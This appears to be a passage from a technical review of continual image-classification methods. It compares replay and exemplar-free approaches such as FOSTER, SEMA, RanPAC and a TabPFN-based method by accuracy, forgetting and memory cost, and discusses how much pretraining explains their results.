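On CIFAR-100, the full method averages 4.4 points more than FOSTER, the best replay method in the comparison, but on ImageNet-R it leads by only 0.4 points. Yi and colleagues were testing their own method and copied the replay scores from an earlier paper, so the 0.4-point lead means little. The SEMA result is more informative because SEMA stores no images, yet it beats FOSTER by 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 and trails it by 0.8 on ImageNet-R.

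On CIFAR-100, Yi and colleagues' method stores about 114 KB of images and centres per class, nearly twice as much as the usual 20 exemplars. They say it needs no more storage than those exemplars, but they count only the images, not the centres, which take 3,072 bytes each. With larger images, the centres add only a small share of the total.

RanPAC isn't in the table, but McDonnell and colleagues report final accuracies of 92.2% and 77.9% for it, higher than the best in the table and also without stored images. Their pretrained network and training set-up may have differed, so we can't tell from this which method is better. But the results suggest that this level of accuracy is possible without local centres or stored images.

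### Learning from exemplars without training

A learner can also keep images and stop training altogether. *Continual Learning Without Continual Training* (Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo, 2026) presents a method that keeps the weights fixed once the classes start to arrive. To learn forks, for example, it adds a few labelled images of forks to its memory, which it uses whenever it classifies an image.

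The method first uses an encoder to turn each image into 16 numbers, taking the stored images into account. The results form a table with one row per exemplar and a column for its label. TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on many datasets, then uses the table to predict the test image's label.

Narayanan and colleagues trained only the encoder, using handwritten letters. Each practice task contained 64 images, 8 to 56 of which served as labelled examples. In about 42% of the tasks, a random rule assigned the labels, so the encoder couldn't rely on a fixed meaning for each shape. They also trained it to identify features that letters share with digits, such as loops and vertical strokes.

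They then tested the method on handwritten digits, adding two classes at a time, with five exemplars per class. Forgetting is again the average drop from peak accuracy.

| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues' method | 79.4% | 7.2 points |
| Dark Experience Replay++ | 74.9% | 27.3 points |
| InfLoRA (adapters on ViT-B/16) | 71.4% | 5.8 points |
| TabPFN on ImageNet features | 63.8% | 9.3 points |
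| L2P | 47.1% | 41.8 points |

The result is low for this dataset but impressive for a method that sees only five images of each digit, since Dark Experience Replay++ had the same number of exemplars but trained on 1,000 images of each. The random features in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* reached 98.3% with no exemplars, after one pass over all the training images. If the learner can see every image once before deleting it, summarizing all of them works much better than keeping five of each digit.

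The method also loses accuracy on old classes, even though no weight changes. In one run, accuracy on the digits 2 and 3 fell from 80% to 56% when 6 and 7 arrived. The method misclassified 108 images that it had previously classified correctly, and 92 of these were 2s that it now labeled as 7s. The encoder's description of the strokes in these images had barely changed, but the stored 7s resembled these 2s, and five exemplars of each digit weren't enough to distinguish them.

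The memory grows by five images per class without limit, so it eventually becomes larger than any exemplar set the encoder was trained on. Narayanan and colleagues suggest drawing several smaller subsets with equal numbers per class, making a prediction from each, and averaging the probabilities. Exceeding the training size isn't necessarily harmful. In a test with rotated digits, the method used all 250 exemplars at once, more than four times as many as the largest set used in training, and its average forgetting was about zero.

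The number of classes is a harder limit. This version of TabPFN can handle at most ten, and the ten digits already reach that maximum. Using smaller subsets of the memory doesn't help, because a subset with examples of every class still has as many classes as the full memory. To learn CIFAR-100, the method would need a different classifier or a way to combine predictions over different groups of classes.

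### How much the pretraining explains

One objection to all these results is that the pretraining data may already have covered the test classes. ImageNet-21k has thousands of classes of everyday objects and animals, and CIFAR-100 has a smaller set of the same kind. If the network learned to recognise cups during pretraining, adding cups as a "new" class only attaches a label to something it can already distinguish.

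The evidence on this is indirect. The classes of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A all come from ImageNet, yet class means score only 61.2% and 49.3% on the two datasets, so having seen a class in some form doesn't guarantee a high score. Jiang and colleagues also got good results on classes left out of pretraining, using 2,175 transmitters for pretraining and 669 others for testing, as did Narayanan and colleagues, who went from letters to digits. But in both cases the new classes were the same kind of data as the pretraining classes, and some letters, such as o and l, look almost exactly like digits. A direct test would remove the test classes from the pretraining data, train the network again and measure how much accuracy falls.

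Overlap alone can't explain why SEMA beats FOSTER on CIFAR-100, because both start from the same network. It may still favour methods that barely change the features, since features that already separate the test classes are best left unchanged.

A second objection is that frozen features do poorly on data unlike the pretraining images. The digit experiment supports this. With the same memory and TabPFN as the classifier, features learned from letters gave 79.4%, while features from an ImageNet network, compressed to 16 numbers, gave 63.8%. Similarly, RanPAC comes within two points of joint training on CIFAR-100 but is about nine points below it on ImageNet-R and on car models.

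Part of this weakness comes from relying on class means alone. On car models, class means scored 37.7%, but adding the shared matrix raised accuracy to 62.2% with the same frozen features, so the features held information that the class means didn't capture. McDonnell and colleagues acknowledge that RanPAC depends completely on a good general-purpose extractor and would be unlikely to work as well in a network trained from scratch.

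Memory use still grows with the number of classes when class summaries replace images. On CIFAR-100, a mean takes as much space as an image, so the usual memory would run out at the same number of classes as with iCaRL. Until then, each class mean keeps its full precision, while iCaRL keeps fewer images per class as classes are added. Larger images take far more space than a mean, so the memory usually given to ImageNet exemplars would hold 980,000 class means.

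Storing class means instead of images also ties the learner to one feature extractor. Class means from the old network are useless in a new one, and the learner no longer has the images it would need to recompute them. If it had kept the images, it could run them through a better network when one became available.
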